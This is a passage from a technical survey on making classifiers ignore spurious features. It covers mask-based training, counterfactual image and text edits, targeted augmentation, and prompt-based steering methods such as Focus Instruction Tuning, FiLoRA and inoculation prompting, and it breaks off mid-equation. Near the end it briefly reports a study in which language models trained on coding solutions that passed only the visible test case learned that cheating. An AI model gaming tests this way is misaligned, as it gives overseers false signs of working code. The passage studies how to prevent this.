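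On the standard version, worst-group accuracy improves only slightly and remains far below the 91.4% that a method with group labels reached in the 2025 comparison. Masks have an advantage on the harder version because importance weights are undefined when a group is empty. CLIP contributed to that result by finding the bird, but it was bad at telling the two kinds apart, which the trained network learned to do from the labels.

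The labels in the harder version fit two tasks equally well, so Petryk and colleagues also used it to test steering directly. They kept the training images and labels but changed the phrases to "nature scene", "outdoor scene" and "landscape". The network's worst-group accuracy at classifying the background was then 80.2%, compared with 72.9% for ERM, which suggests that changing the phrases alone can steer the network towards either task.

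In addition to the phrases, Petryk and colleagues used validation images with balanced backgrounds to choose their settings. A developer with only correlated data wouldn't have those images. The method also fails when CLIP highlights the wrong region, and the researchers warn that CLIP may have its own biases.

### Features that share pixels with the core feature

A mask can mark which pixels the classifier should ignore, but not which property of those pixels. In the coloured-digit experiments, the same pixels carry both the digit's shape and its colour, so a mask can't exclude the colour without also excluding the shape. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that estimates people's ages from photographs in which age is correlated with race. Both are visible in the face, so no mask can separate them.

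Marking parts of an input doesn't work when a spurious feature affects the whole input, like the traces that a scanner leaves in an X-ray. Similarly, if a reward model prefers long responses, there is nothing to mark because no particular word makes a response long. Masking also doesn't help with a word like "not", because the classifier still needs it.

Even a spurious object with clear edges may be correlated with features outside its mask. In the skin lesion data, Heo and colleagues noticed that images with coloured patches also show the lesion at a smaller scale. A classifier that ignores the patch can still guess that a lesion is harmless from its size in the image.

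Changing how the input is stored sometimes helps. If a developer converts the coloured digits from red, green and blue values to separate values for brightness and hue, a mask can cover the hue and leave the shape visible. This requires a known formula that separates the two features, and no such formula exists for age and race in a photograph of a face.

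## Editing training examples so that a spurious feature stops predicting the label

A program can repaint a digit and keep its label, even though no mask can separate the digit's colour from its shape. Training a classifier on both the original and repainted digits pairs the same shape and label with two colours, so colour becomes less useful for predicting the label.

Developers can express prior knowledge by editing training examples in two ways. A *factual edit* changes a spurious feature and keeps the label, which marks the feature as irrelevant. A *counterfactual edit* changes both the core feature and the label, which marks the core feature as the one that matters.

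### Both edits on the bird example

In a factual edit, the developer copies each of the 1,000 bird images, moves the bird in the copy to the opposite background and keeps the label. The background matches the label in 950 of the originals and 50 of the copies, so it matches in half of the 2,000 images, as it does after importance weighting.

In a counterfactual edit, the developer keeps the background, replaces each waterbird with a landbird and vice versa, and switches the label. The background again matches the label in 50 of the copies.

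| Training data | Background matches the label | Shape matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original images | 95% | 90% |
| Plus 60 copies with the opposite background | 89.9% | 90% |
| Plus 1,000 copies with a random background | 72.5% | 90% |
| Plus 1,000 copies with the opposite background | 50% | 90% |
| Plus 1,000 copies with the other kind of bird | 50% | 90% |

The shape outweighs the background once the background matches less than 90% of the time, which takes only about 60 copies. A real network may need more, because it can memorize 60 images.

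Importance weighting relies on the 25 original waterbirds on land, whereas the training set contains 500 different waterbirds on land after the background swaps. Swapping also works when the original data have no waterbirds on land, a case in which importance weighting fails.

The two edits affect unnoticed features differently. A counterfactual edit, which changes the bird and the label, breaks the link between the label and everything the developer leaves unchanged. Suppose each photograph has a watermark that matches the label 95% of the time. If the developer changes only the scenery, the watermark still matches 95% of the time, but if the developer changes the bird and the label, it matches in half of the images.

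### Replacing the object or the background in photographs

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make both kinds of image by filling in one region. With m as the mask of the background and x̂ as the new pixels, the images are

$$x_{\text{fact}} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \hat{x}, \qquad x_{\text{cf}} = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot \hat{x}$$

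Their counterfactual images contain no object at all, so training only has to lower the probability of the original label y:

$$\ell\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \ell\big(f(x_{\text{fact}}),\, y\big) - \log\big(1 - p(y \mid x_{\text{cf}})\big)$$

With only two classes, this teaches the classifier to answer "landbird" for an empty lake.

They filled the regions with grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiles of background or the output of a generative network. They tested the results on Waterbirds and on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. The "wrong background" test set for Waterbirds contains only birds on the opposite background, and the one for ImageNet-9 contains only objects on a background from another class.

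| Training method | Waterbirds, usual background | Waterbirds, wrong background | ImageNet-9, original | ImageNet-9, wrong background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.4% | 76.1% | 82.0% | 47.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.4% | 77.6% | 82.5% | 48.5% |
| Object replaced by tiles | 96.1% | 81.6% | 81.9% | 45.9% |
| Object replaced by generated scenery | 95.2% | 85.6% | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Background replaced by noise | 98.4% | 80.7% | 83.2% | 53.0% |
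| Both edits and gradient penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% | 81.9% | 55.5% |

In the last row, the ImageNet-9 version shuffles the background's pixels instead of using noise. The combination did best on the wrong backgrounds in both datasets, which suggests the methods help in different ways. Replacing backgrounds also raised accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 images, perhaps because it gives the network more pictures of each object.

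The gains were smaller on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. On cameras absent from the training data, no single edit did better than the gradient penalty alone, but removing the animal and adding the penalty did better than either alone. Chang and colleagues note that they had not adapted the generative network to these photographs.

Newer generators make more realistic backgrounds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) creates four versions of each Waterbirds image, one each with an ocean, a lake, mountains and a forest. Adding four such versions of every image to the bird example would lower the share of images whose background matches the label to 59%.

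Masks are also starting to take less human effort to produce. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a second network to separate objects from backgrounds, using a few hundred images whose patches people have labelled. They report that swapping backgrounds this way works even when no training image goes against the spurious correlation.

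### Rewriting text

Text has no background to cut out, so for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers to rewrite film reviews. The workers reversed the sentiment of each review while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For example, they might change "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" or put "supposed to be" before "fantastic". A revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

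Workers had no reason to change words like "horror" and "romantic", so these words appear in both the original review and the version rewritten to express the opposite sentiment. In the combined data, they no longer predict sentiment. The table compares a linear classifier with BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
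| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

High accuracy on rewritten reviews is partly due to training on similar ones, so other kinds of text are a better test. BERT trained on both original and rewritten reviews was more accurate on Amazon reviews than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews (85.1% against 80.0%). It was also more accurate on tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

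Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference by having workers rewrite either the premise or the hypothesis. A network that saw only the hypotheses was 60.2% accurate on ordinary pairs after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Its accuracy fell to 44.0% when most of the 8,300 training pairs were rewritten ones, because the same hypothesis then appeared with different labels.

However, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding rewritten pairs to the training data improved generalization no more than adding a similar number of ordinary pairs, and sometimes made models less robust to difficult examples.

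### Edits that change only some of the core features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that this happens because counterfactual edits make every unedited feature look irrelevant, which is usually an advantage. Suppose an editor turns ducks into landbirds, and landbirds into ducks, by changing only their bills. If the feet match the label in 90% of the originals, they match in 10% of the edited copies and 50% of the combined data. The classifier then has no more reason to use the feet than to use the background.

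They prove this for a linear model with several core features. If the edits change all of them, the best model ignores the spurious features. If the edits change only some, the model also ignores the rest of the core features, and can have a larger error than without edited data. They put the threshold for this larger error at about 77% of the core features' strength, measured by the squared length of their average values. Solving the stated equations directly gives 50% instead, but with either threshold, editing a small part of the core can be worse than editing nothing.

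In language inference, for example, a worker can turn "the two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A model trained only on verb changes may not learn to use the numbers.

To test this, Joshi and He sorted the rewritten pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

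| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: insertions | Test: replaced phrases | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14. Training on phrase replacements generalized better to other kinds of edits, probably because replacing a phrase can change a sentence in many ways.

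Including more types of edit raised accuracy on the separate MNLI dataset when the total was fixed at 1,400 pairs. Collecting more edits under the same instructions helped little. Edited data did better than ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, which suggests that workers kept making the same kinds of change. Edits also helped stronger models less. On MNLI, they raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

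Workers' habits can even strengthen a shortcut. Many workers created contradictions by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction better in the edited data than in the original. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

### Keeping the useful part of the background

A factual edit can have the opposite fault of changing too much. The builders of Waterbirds chose its backgrounds, so replacing them loses no useful information. But wild elephants live in savannas and not in Guatemalan forests, so a real background can help identify a blurred animal.

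In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) sort features by whether they are related to the label and whether they vary between *domains* (here, cameras, hospitals or microphones).

| | Related to the label across all domains | Unrelated to the label across all domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies between domains** | Habitat | Exact arrangement of trees |
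| **Same in all domains** | The animal | Direction the animal faces |

Habitat is therefore a core feature, even though it is part of the background. The arrangement of trees is spurious, but it can predict the species in the training data because each camera photographs only a few species and always the same trees. Adding more photographs from the same cameras won't change that.

*Generic augmentation*, such as flipping the image, changes only the feature in the bottom right cell. *Domain-invariant augmentation* changes both features in the top row. *Targeted augmentation* changes only the one in the top right.

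Gao and colleagues compare these in a linear model with p features that vary between domains, of which p_r are useful, and D training domains. Let K be the extra error of a model that ignores all p features, compared with the best possible model. Domain-invariant augmentation has an expected extra error of K however many domains there are. Without augmentation, or with generic augmentation, the extra error is at least

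$$K\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

when D is less than p. With targeted augmentation, it is at most

$$K\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2\,(p_r+2)\,\ln(4Dp_r)}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

Here γ² measures how much a feature varies between domains relative to how much it varies within one, and must be above 1. r can be any number between 0 and 1 for which D > 2(p_r + 2) ln(4Dp_r)/(1 − r)².

Suppose 5 of 505 features are useful, γ² is 10 and there are 250 domains. The extra error is at least 50% of K without augmentation and at most 3.4% of K with targeted augmentation (using r = 0.3). Targeted augmentation lowers the error because the model no longer has to learn from 250 domains that 500 features are irrelevant.

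The theorems assume unlimited examples from each domain and new domains drawn from the same population as the training domains. They don't cover a correlation that reverses, as in the bird example. In simulations with few examples, generic augmentation also helped, and domain-invariant augmentation did better than no augmentation when there were few domains.

Gao and colleagues designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real tasks:

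- **Wildlife photographs** from 243 cameras. They paste the animal onto backgrounds only from cameras that have also seen its species, which roughly preserves the habitat.
- **Tumour slides** from three hospitals. They vary the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals, and leave the shapes of the cells alone.
- **Bird calls** from nine microphones. They paste each call onto recordings from the same region and vary the volume, so that the insects in the background still fit the region.

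The table gives results on new cameras, hospitals and microphones. The tumour figures are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores averaged over species. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its examples that the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species.

| Training method | Wildlife | Tumours | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | – | 27.8 |
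| Best generic or domain-invariant method | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | – | 33.7 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Pasting onto any background gave about 70% of the improvement on wildlife and 60% on bird calls, and preserving the habitat gave the rest. For CLIP, which starts with much broader training, targeted augmentation added only 1.1 points on tumours and 2.0 on wildlife.

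### Mixing images in frequency space

These augmentations need masks or knowledge of stains. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for every dataset. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phase preserves most of the outlines, and the amplitude carries much of the overall colour and texture.

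The method therefore keeps the phase of a labelled image x₁ and mixes its amplitude A with that of an image x₂ from another domain:

$$\hat{A} = (1-\lambda)\,A(x_1) + \lambda\,A(x_2)$$

It turns this back into an image x_f and blends it with an ordinary mixture of the two images' pixels:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\lambda_2)\,x_f + \lambda_2\big[(1-\lambda_1)\,x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2\big]$$

On new domains, this method scored 36.3 on wildlife, 96.3 on tumours and 38.3 on bird calls. It also raised accuracy on galaxy photographs taken by a new telescope from 49.5% to 62.3%.

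The tumour score isn't directly comparable with the 90.5 from 2023, because Wang and colleagues also trained on unlabelled images from the new domains. That training alone gave 91.4 on tumours. Mixing pixels without mixing amplitudes lowered the score to 69.8, perhaps because mixing pixels blurs the cells.

The method still relies on prior knowledge because it assumes that the core feature is mostly in the phase. If a bird's colour identified its species, mixing amplitudes could hide that colour. The results also depend on λ₁ and λ₂, and got worse with too much mixing.

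### Asking a teacher to check the edits

All these edits require someone to decide in advance what to change. Bender, Delzer and colleagues avoid this in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) by letting the classifier's own mistakes determine the edits. Their method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, starts with an ordinary trained classifier and repeats these steps:

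1. A generator edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

If the bird classifier relies on the background, the generator can change the classifier's prediction for a duck by turning the lake into a forest. The teacher still labels the bird a duck, so the method adds the edited image, a waterbird on land, to the training data. The teacher has to recognize a duck but doesn't need prior knowledge that backgrounds are a problem.

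As described in the paper's text, the method also adds images whose core feature did change, and gives them the new label, but the paper's algorithm leaves these images out. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which uses the method with another generator, also discards them.

Bender and colleagues tried four teachers:

- The **human** looks at each pair of images and accepts or rejects the edit.
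- The **oracle** is a second classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. It adds an edited image if it disagrees with the first classifier about it.
- The **mask-based** teacher checks whether most of the change lies inside a mask of the core feature.
- The **random** teacher decides by coin flip.

On images of a bright or dark square against a bright or dark background, the first three teachers all improved the classifier, and the oracle improved it most. With the random teacher, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from having more images.

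The main experiments used the oracle. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups. The spurious features were background brightness for squares, a copyright tag for smiles, the person's sex for blond hair, the hospital for tumours, and size for follicles, ovarian structures that biologists classify by their cell layers.

| Method | Squares | Smiles | Blond hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
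| Original classifier | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random edits by a generator | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Gradient penalty on internal features | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Edits checked by the oracle | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

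Bender and colleagues note that the competing methods had perfect group labels. But the oracle is also a strong source of knowledge, because training it required data without the spurious correlation. A developer with such data could train the final classifier on it directly. The table shows how well the method can work with a very good teacher, and a human who checks thousands of images may do worse.

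The teacher also helps choose between versions of the classifier. Bender and colleagues edit the validation images and measure how often the core feature changes, rather than comparing validation accuracy, which a shortcut can inflate. If the classifier changes its answer only when the duck changes, it probably relies on the duck.

### Artefacts and accidental changes

The method also needs a good generator. With three older generators, accuracy on the tumour slides was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, no better than the original classifier's 55.3%. Bender and colleagues say such generators may fail to change the classifier's answer, produce too little variety or favour features that cover few pixels.

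Any edit can also leave a trace that the classifier learns to detect. Suppose moving a bird to the opposite background leaves a faint seam around it. The background then matches the label in 95% of the images without a seam and 5% of those with one. A classifier can follow the background when there is no seam and predict the opposite label when there is one. This rule is 95% accurate on all 2,000 images, versus 90% for the shape rule, so the edits have no effect on how the classifier treats ordinary photographs. A developer could prevent this by training only on edited images that show every bird once on water and once on land, so that every image has a seam.

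Kaushik and colleagues found such traces in rewritten reviews, which BERT could tell from the originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On inference pairs, BERT did little better than guessing. Chang and colleagues used rectangles to remove objects from ImageNet-9 images, because a hole cut along an object's outline would still reveal the object. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) says that images generated from text alone often don't match the real training data, and that editing existing images preserves more of their content.

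An edit that accidentally changes the core feature makes the label wrong. If a quarter of the background swaps also turned the bird into the other kind, its shape would match the label in 70% of the copies and 80% of the combined data. If all of them did, the shape would match the label in half of the combined data and be as useless as the background. Generic methods that blend two images sometimes lowered performance, and Gao and colleagues suspect a similar cause, since blending tumour slides mixes the shapes of their cells.

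People can catch some of these errors by checking the edits. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every rewritten review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They had three other workers check the label of each inference pair and discarded about 9% of the data.

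## Telling a language model in words which features to use

A developer who uses a language model as a classifier can write "ignore the length of the review" in the prompt, which is quicker than editing thousands of examples. This only works if the instruction changes which features the model relies on, and in early tests it often didn't.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can classify texts without further training through *in-context learning*. The user gives it a prompt containing a few labelled examples and a new text, and the model predicts the label of the new text. With so few examples, two features may both match the label in every one.

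In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately wrote prompts in which two features explained the labels equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could have meant sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews, for which the two features give opposite labels. A model that labels 80% of these texts by sentiment therefore labels the other 20% by topic, and a 50% split means no bias toward either feature.

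The tests used two versions of GPT-3 in January 2023. Davinci was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples and each test had 1,200 texts. The tests covered four tasks and set each task's standard label against alternatives such as length, punctuation and word overlap.

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to almost any alternative. In language inference and question answering, davinci tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the meaning of the text. Neither model clearly preferred a comment's toxicity to features such as the religion or gender it mentioned.

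Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the alternative feature. They tried four changes to the prompt:

- **Label words** replace 0 and 1 with words that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- **An instruction** at the start tells the model which feature to use.
- **Explanations** after each example state how the feature leads to the label.
- **Clear examples** replace half of the ambiguous ones, so that only the alternative feature matches every label.

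The table shows how often text-davinci-002 used the alternative feature. The last four columns are for language inference.

| Change to the prompt | Average, all tasks | Genre (government or fiction) | Negation | Length | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 39.2% |
| Label words | 54.9% | 95.5% | 33.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% |
| Instruction | 54.7% | 70.7% | 63.4% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
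| Explanations | 64.3% | 76.4% | 43.8% | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| Clear examples | 51.6% | 66.0% | 35.4% | 40.1% | 51.9% |

When instructed to use a particular feature, the model did so only slightly more than half the time on average. Instructions worked for genre and negation but not for word overlap. They didn't help davinci, whose average fell from 46.9% to 44.5%, although label words raised it to 62.5%. In the sentiment task, neither an instruction nor clear examples got text-davinci-002 to use punctuation instead of sentiment.

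For genre, two label words worked better than eight clear examples. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a task the model has already learned, rather than by learning the rule from the examples. If so, a prompt can select a familiar feature much more easily than an unfamiliar one.

GPT-3 is now far out of date, and Si and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are better at overriding the usual meanings of labels. But instructions alone also had little effect in a later test on three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on questions that invite a social stereotype. Telling the models to ignore the social group changed their accuracy by less than five percentage points, and it made Llama less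 accurate.

### Training a model to follow focus instructions

Lamb and colleagues therefore train the model to follow such instructions, a method they call *Focus Instruction Tuning* (FIT). The developer lists the core feature and one or more spurious features, then assigns a label to each value of each spurious feature. In one of their datasets, the task is language inference and the spurious feature is the genre of the text. They assigned "entailment" to travel writing, "neutral" to fiction and "contradiction" to government documents.

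For each training example, the method picks a random instruction. It may tell the model to focus on one feature, to ignore one, or to focus on one and ignore another. In 5% of cases there is no focus instruction, so that the model also learns the ordinary task. The correct answer, or *focus label*, depends on the instruction:

$$y_{\text{focus}} = \begin{cases} y_s & \text{if the instruction says to focus on the spurious feature} \\ y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

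Here y is the true label and y_s is the label assigned to the value s of the spurious feature. Suppose a travel guide says "The museum is closed on Mondays", and the hypothesis is "Visitors can tour the museum on Monday". Then y is contradiction, but y_s is entailment, because that is the label assigned to travel writing.

| Instruction | Focus label |
|---|---|
| None | Contradiction |
| Focus on the logical relation | Contradiction |
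| Ignore the genre | Contradiction |
| Focus on the genre | Entailment |
| Focus on the genre and ignore the logical relation | Entailment |

Training minimizes the usual loss, with the focus label as the target:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{focus}} \mid I,\, I_{\text{focus}},\, x)\big]$$

I is the task description, I_focus is the focus instruction, and x is the text. Suppose the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and entailment a probability of 0.1, regardless of the instruction. Its loss on the museum example is 0.22 when the model is told to ignore the genre and 2.30 when it is told to focus on the genre. The model can lower both losses only by making its answer depend on the instruction.

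### Tests on inference and social bias

Lamb and colleagues built four test sets for the language-inference experiment. In the first three, the label assigned to each genre was the true label for one third, 10% and 90% of the pairs, respectively. In the fourth, they assigned the labels to different genres, and the assigned label was again the true label for 90% of the pairs.

The other test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes an engineering interview with a man and a woman and asks who posed a technical question. The core feature is what the text says, and the spurious feature's label is the stereotyped answer. Lamb and colleagues trained the models on six kinds of bias and tested them on three others.

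They compared FIT with ordinary fine-tuning on the true labels and with fine-tuning on the focus labels without the instructions. The table gives the share of Llama's answers that matched the focus label. The inference figures are averages over the four test sets.

| Training | Ignore the genre | Focus on the genre | Ignore bias, trained / new kinds | Focus on bias, trained / new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
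| None | 68.2% | 37.0% | 50.8% / 62.7% | 53.3% / 42.1% |
| True labels | 87.9% | 35.2% | 99.9% / 98.9% | 24.8% / 24.4% |
| Focus labels, no instructions | 72.0% | 55.2% | 85.2% / 91.0% | 40.3% / 31.7% |
| FIT | 86.5% | 92.9% | 99.6% / 97.9% | 94.3% / 83.2% |

FIT was the only method that could do both tasks. The results were similar for Mistral. For Vicuna, FIT was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at ignoring the genre (78.1% versus 89.1%).

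Lamb and colleagues also tested the models on three genres that were absent from training, including face-to-face conversations. FIT models still gave the true label more than 80% of the time when instructed to ignore the genre. They rarely gave the label assigned to the genre when instructed to focus on it, because the training data had not shown which label went with each new genre.

The models had therefore learned a list of three genres and their labels from the instruction to focus on the genre. The models did better on new kinds of bias because they could infer the stereotyped answer from what they had already learned about stereotypes.

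Rewording the instructions made little difference, but overlapping features were a problem. When Lamb and colleagues trained Llama on two of the three kinds of word overlap in HANS, it was less accurate on the third, perhaps because a single sentence pair can fit all three.

### The effect of balanced training data

In the inference training set, each genre appeared equally often with each true label, so genre did not help predict the label. Lamb and colleagues balanced the data this way to keep the model from using one feature when the instruction named another. But the balancing had already removed the shortcut that the model was instructed to ignore.

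After ordinary fine-tuning on the true labels, which never mentions genre, Llama's accuracy varied by less than a point between the test sets. The model had learned to ignore the genre from the balanced data alone. FIT added the ability to switch to the genre on request, which is useful to someone who wants one model for both tasks.

Suppose a developer in the bird example skips balancing, attaches "ignore the background" to the 1,000 original images, and uses the true labels as targets. The instruction is the same for every image, so its loss is the ordinary ERM loss, and the best predictor still predicts from the background. A model trained this way could give each image the same answer whether the prompt said to ignore the background or to focus on it.

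A pretrained model already associates something with the word "ignore", which might help, but the training loss would work against it. Importance weights or background swaps would solve the problem, but the model would then learn to ignore the background even without the instruction.

Lamb and colleagues point to BBQ as evidence that FIT also works on data they did not balance. But the table suggests the stereotype was not a useful shortcut there either. The model trained on true labels was almost always right, and its answers matched the stereotype only 24.8% of the time. The stereotyped answer must therefore be correct for about a quarter of the test questions, less than the third expected from guessing among three options. If the training questions were similar, relying on stereotypes would have raised the loss. These experiments don't test whether FIT can suppress a shortcut that lowers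 the training loss.

### FiLoRA's gates

*FiLoRA* tries to control the computation inside the model as well as its answers. It builds on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and learns an update to add to it. The update is the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights, but an update of rank 8 has only 64,000 parameters to learn.

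FiLoRA learns several such updates, one for each group of features. The groups include semantic content, visual appearance, sound and background. A small network reads the instruction I and computes a *gate* for each group, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the group's update:

$$W' = W + \sum_k a_k(I)\, \Delta W_k$$

Here ΔW_k is the update for group k and a_k is its gate. An instruction to focus on a film's plot might set the gate for semantic content to 0.8 and the gate for visual appearance to 0.2.

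Training again uses different labels for different instructions. One task is to identify a film's genre from its plot summary and poster. The target is the true genre if the instruction emphasizes the plot, and a *proxy label* if it emphasizes the poster's appearance. The developers get the proxy label by having another model predict the genre from colours, lettering and layout. For a romance with a dark poster, the target might be "romance" under the plot instruction and "horror" under the poster instruction.

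An optional penalty also pushes each gate in the direction that the instruction implies. When training includes this penalty, the gates move partly because the penalty pushes them, so their movement is weak evidence about which features the model uses.

The paper measures reliance by how much a small change in a gate would change the prediction:

$$\text{RS}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, I)}{\partial a_k(I)}\right|\right]$$

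With instructions to focus on core features, this sensitivity was 0.184 for core groups and 0.071 for spurious groups. With instructions to ignore core features, it was 0.069 for core groups and 0.153 for spurious groups. With neutral instructions, it was 0.112 and 0.098, respectively. The pattern held for reworded instructions and for instructions that combined several requests.

### Whether the gates control reliance

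These figures measure sensitivity to the gates, but reliance ordinarily means sensitivity to the features of the input. The two are the same only if each group's update handles the features the group is named after. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because every update changes layers that process the plot and the poster together.

A bird classifier with two gates shows how they can differ. Let x_b and x_s again be the background and shape cues, each +1 or −1, and let the log-odds be

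$$2.94\, a_{\text{bird}}\, x_b + 2.20\, a_{\text{scenery}}\, x_s$$

Here the gate named "bird" controls the background, and the gate named "scenery" controls the shape. An instruction to focus on the bird would open the "bird" gate, so the model could appear highly sensitive to core features while relying on the background. Training on the original images would reinforce this, because the target for that instruction is the true label and the background predicts it best. A closed gate can also have high sensitivity, because sensitivity measures the effect of opening the gate slightly.

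The labels raise a further problem, because FiLoRA models learn to give one answer for the plot and another for the poster, so an instruction may simply select one of two labelling tasks. The proxy labels agreed with the true labels for 68% of the films, and for 61% and 59% of the recordings in two collections of emotional recordings. The proxy labels also don't isolate the spurious features completely, because the model that produces them may not follow its instruction to use only the restricted cues.

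Some of the evidence is harder to explain this way. When the developers assigned updates to groups at random, the ratio of core to spurious sensitivity was 1.08, compared with 2.47 for the meaningful groups. In a more direct test, they removed spurious features from the inputs, and FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA or prompting alone.

The removal test changes the input, so it is much closer to a measure of reliance. But it compares training methods rather than instructions. Showing that the instruction controls reliance would require changing the same poster under both instructions and finding that the prediction changes more when the prompt specifies the poster's appearance.

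FiLoRA also changed image captions as requested. When asked to focus on meaning, it described a girl on roller skates talking on her phone, and when asked to focus on appearance, it added her bright blue shirt. However, these instructions also change what a good caption should mention, so the different captions don't show that the model relied on different features to understand the picture.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

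FIT and FiLoRA both need a separate target label for the spurious feature. Two papers from 2025 propose a simpler method called *inoculation prompting*. The developer leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction to the prompts asking for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction at test time.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning the restaurant's ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. They also listed the concepts in each review next to the text, which made the shortcut easier to learn. They reversed the relation in the test reviews, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

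They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these reviews with an added instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. When tested without the instruction, the model was much more accurate than one trained with ordinary prompts. The best of six instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Adding a warning at test time after ordinary training made only a small difference, and even the worst of the six instructions did substantially better.

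This training set had no negative reviews that mentioned ambiance, so importance weighting would have been impossible. An inoculation prompt needs only one sentence about the shortcut, but the developer still has to know what the shortcut is.

The method also worked on a version where the spurious concept was food and the prompts did not list the concepts. The other tests were about behaviour. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programming solutions that cheated by passing only the visible test case. When the training prompts asked for such solutions, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than after ordinary training.

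### Why asking for the shortcut might prevent it

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model. If the prompt already leads the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, the training loss puts less pressure on it to change how it behaves in general.

The bird example can make this concrete. Suppose a model's log-odds are the sum of its own use of the two cues and an extra contribution q to the background's weight, which comes from the prompt "rely on the background":

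$$(q + w_b)\, x_b + w_s\, x_s$$

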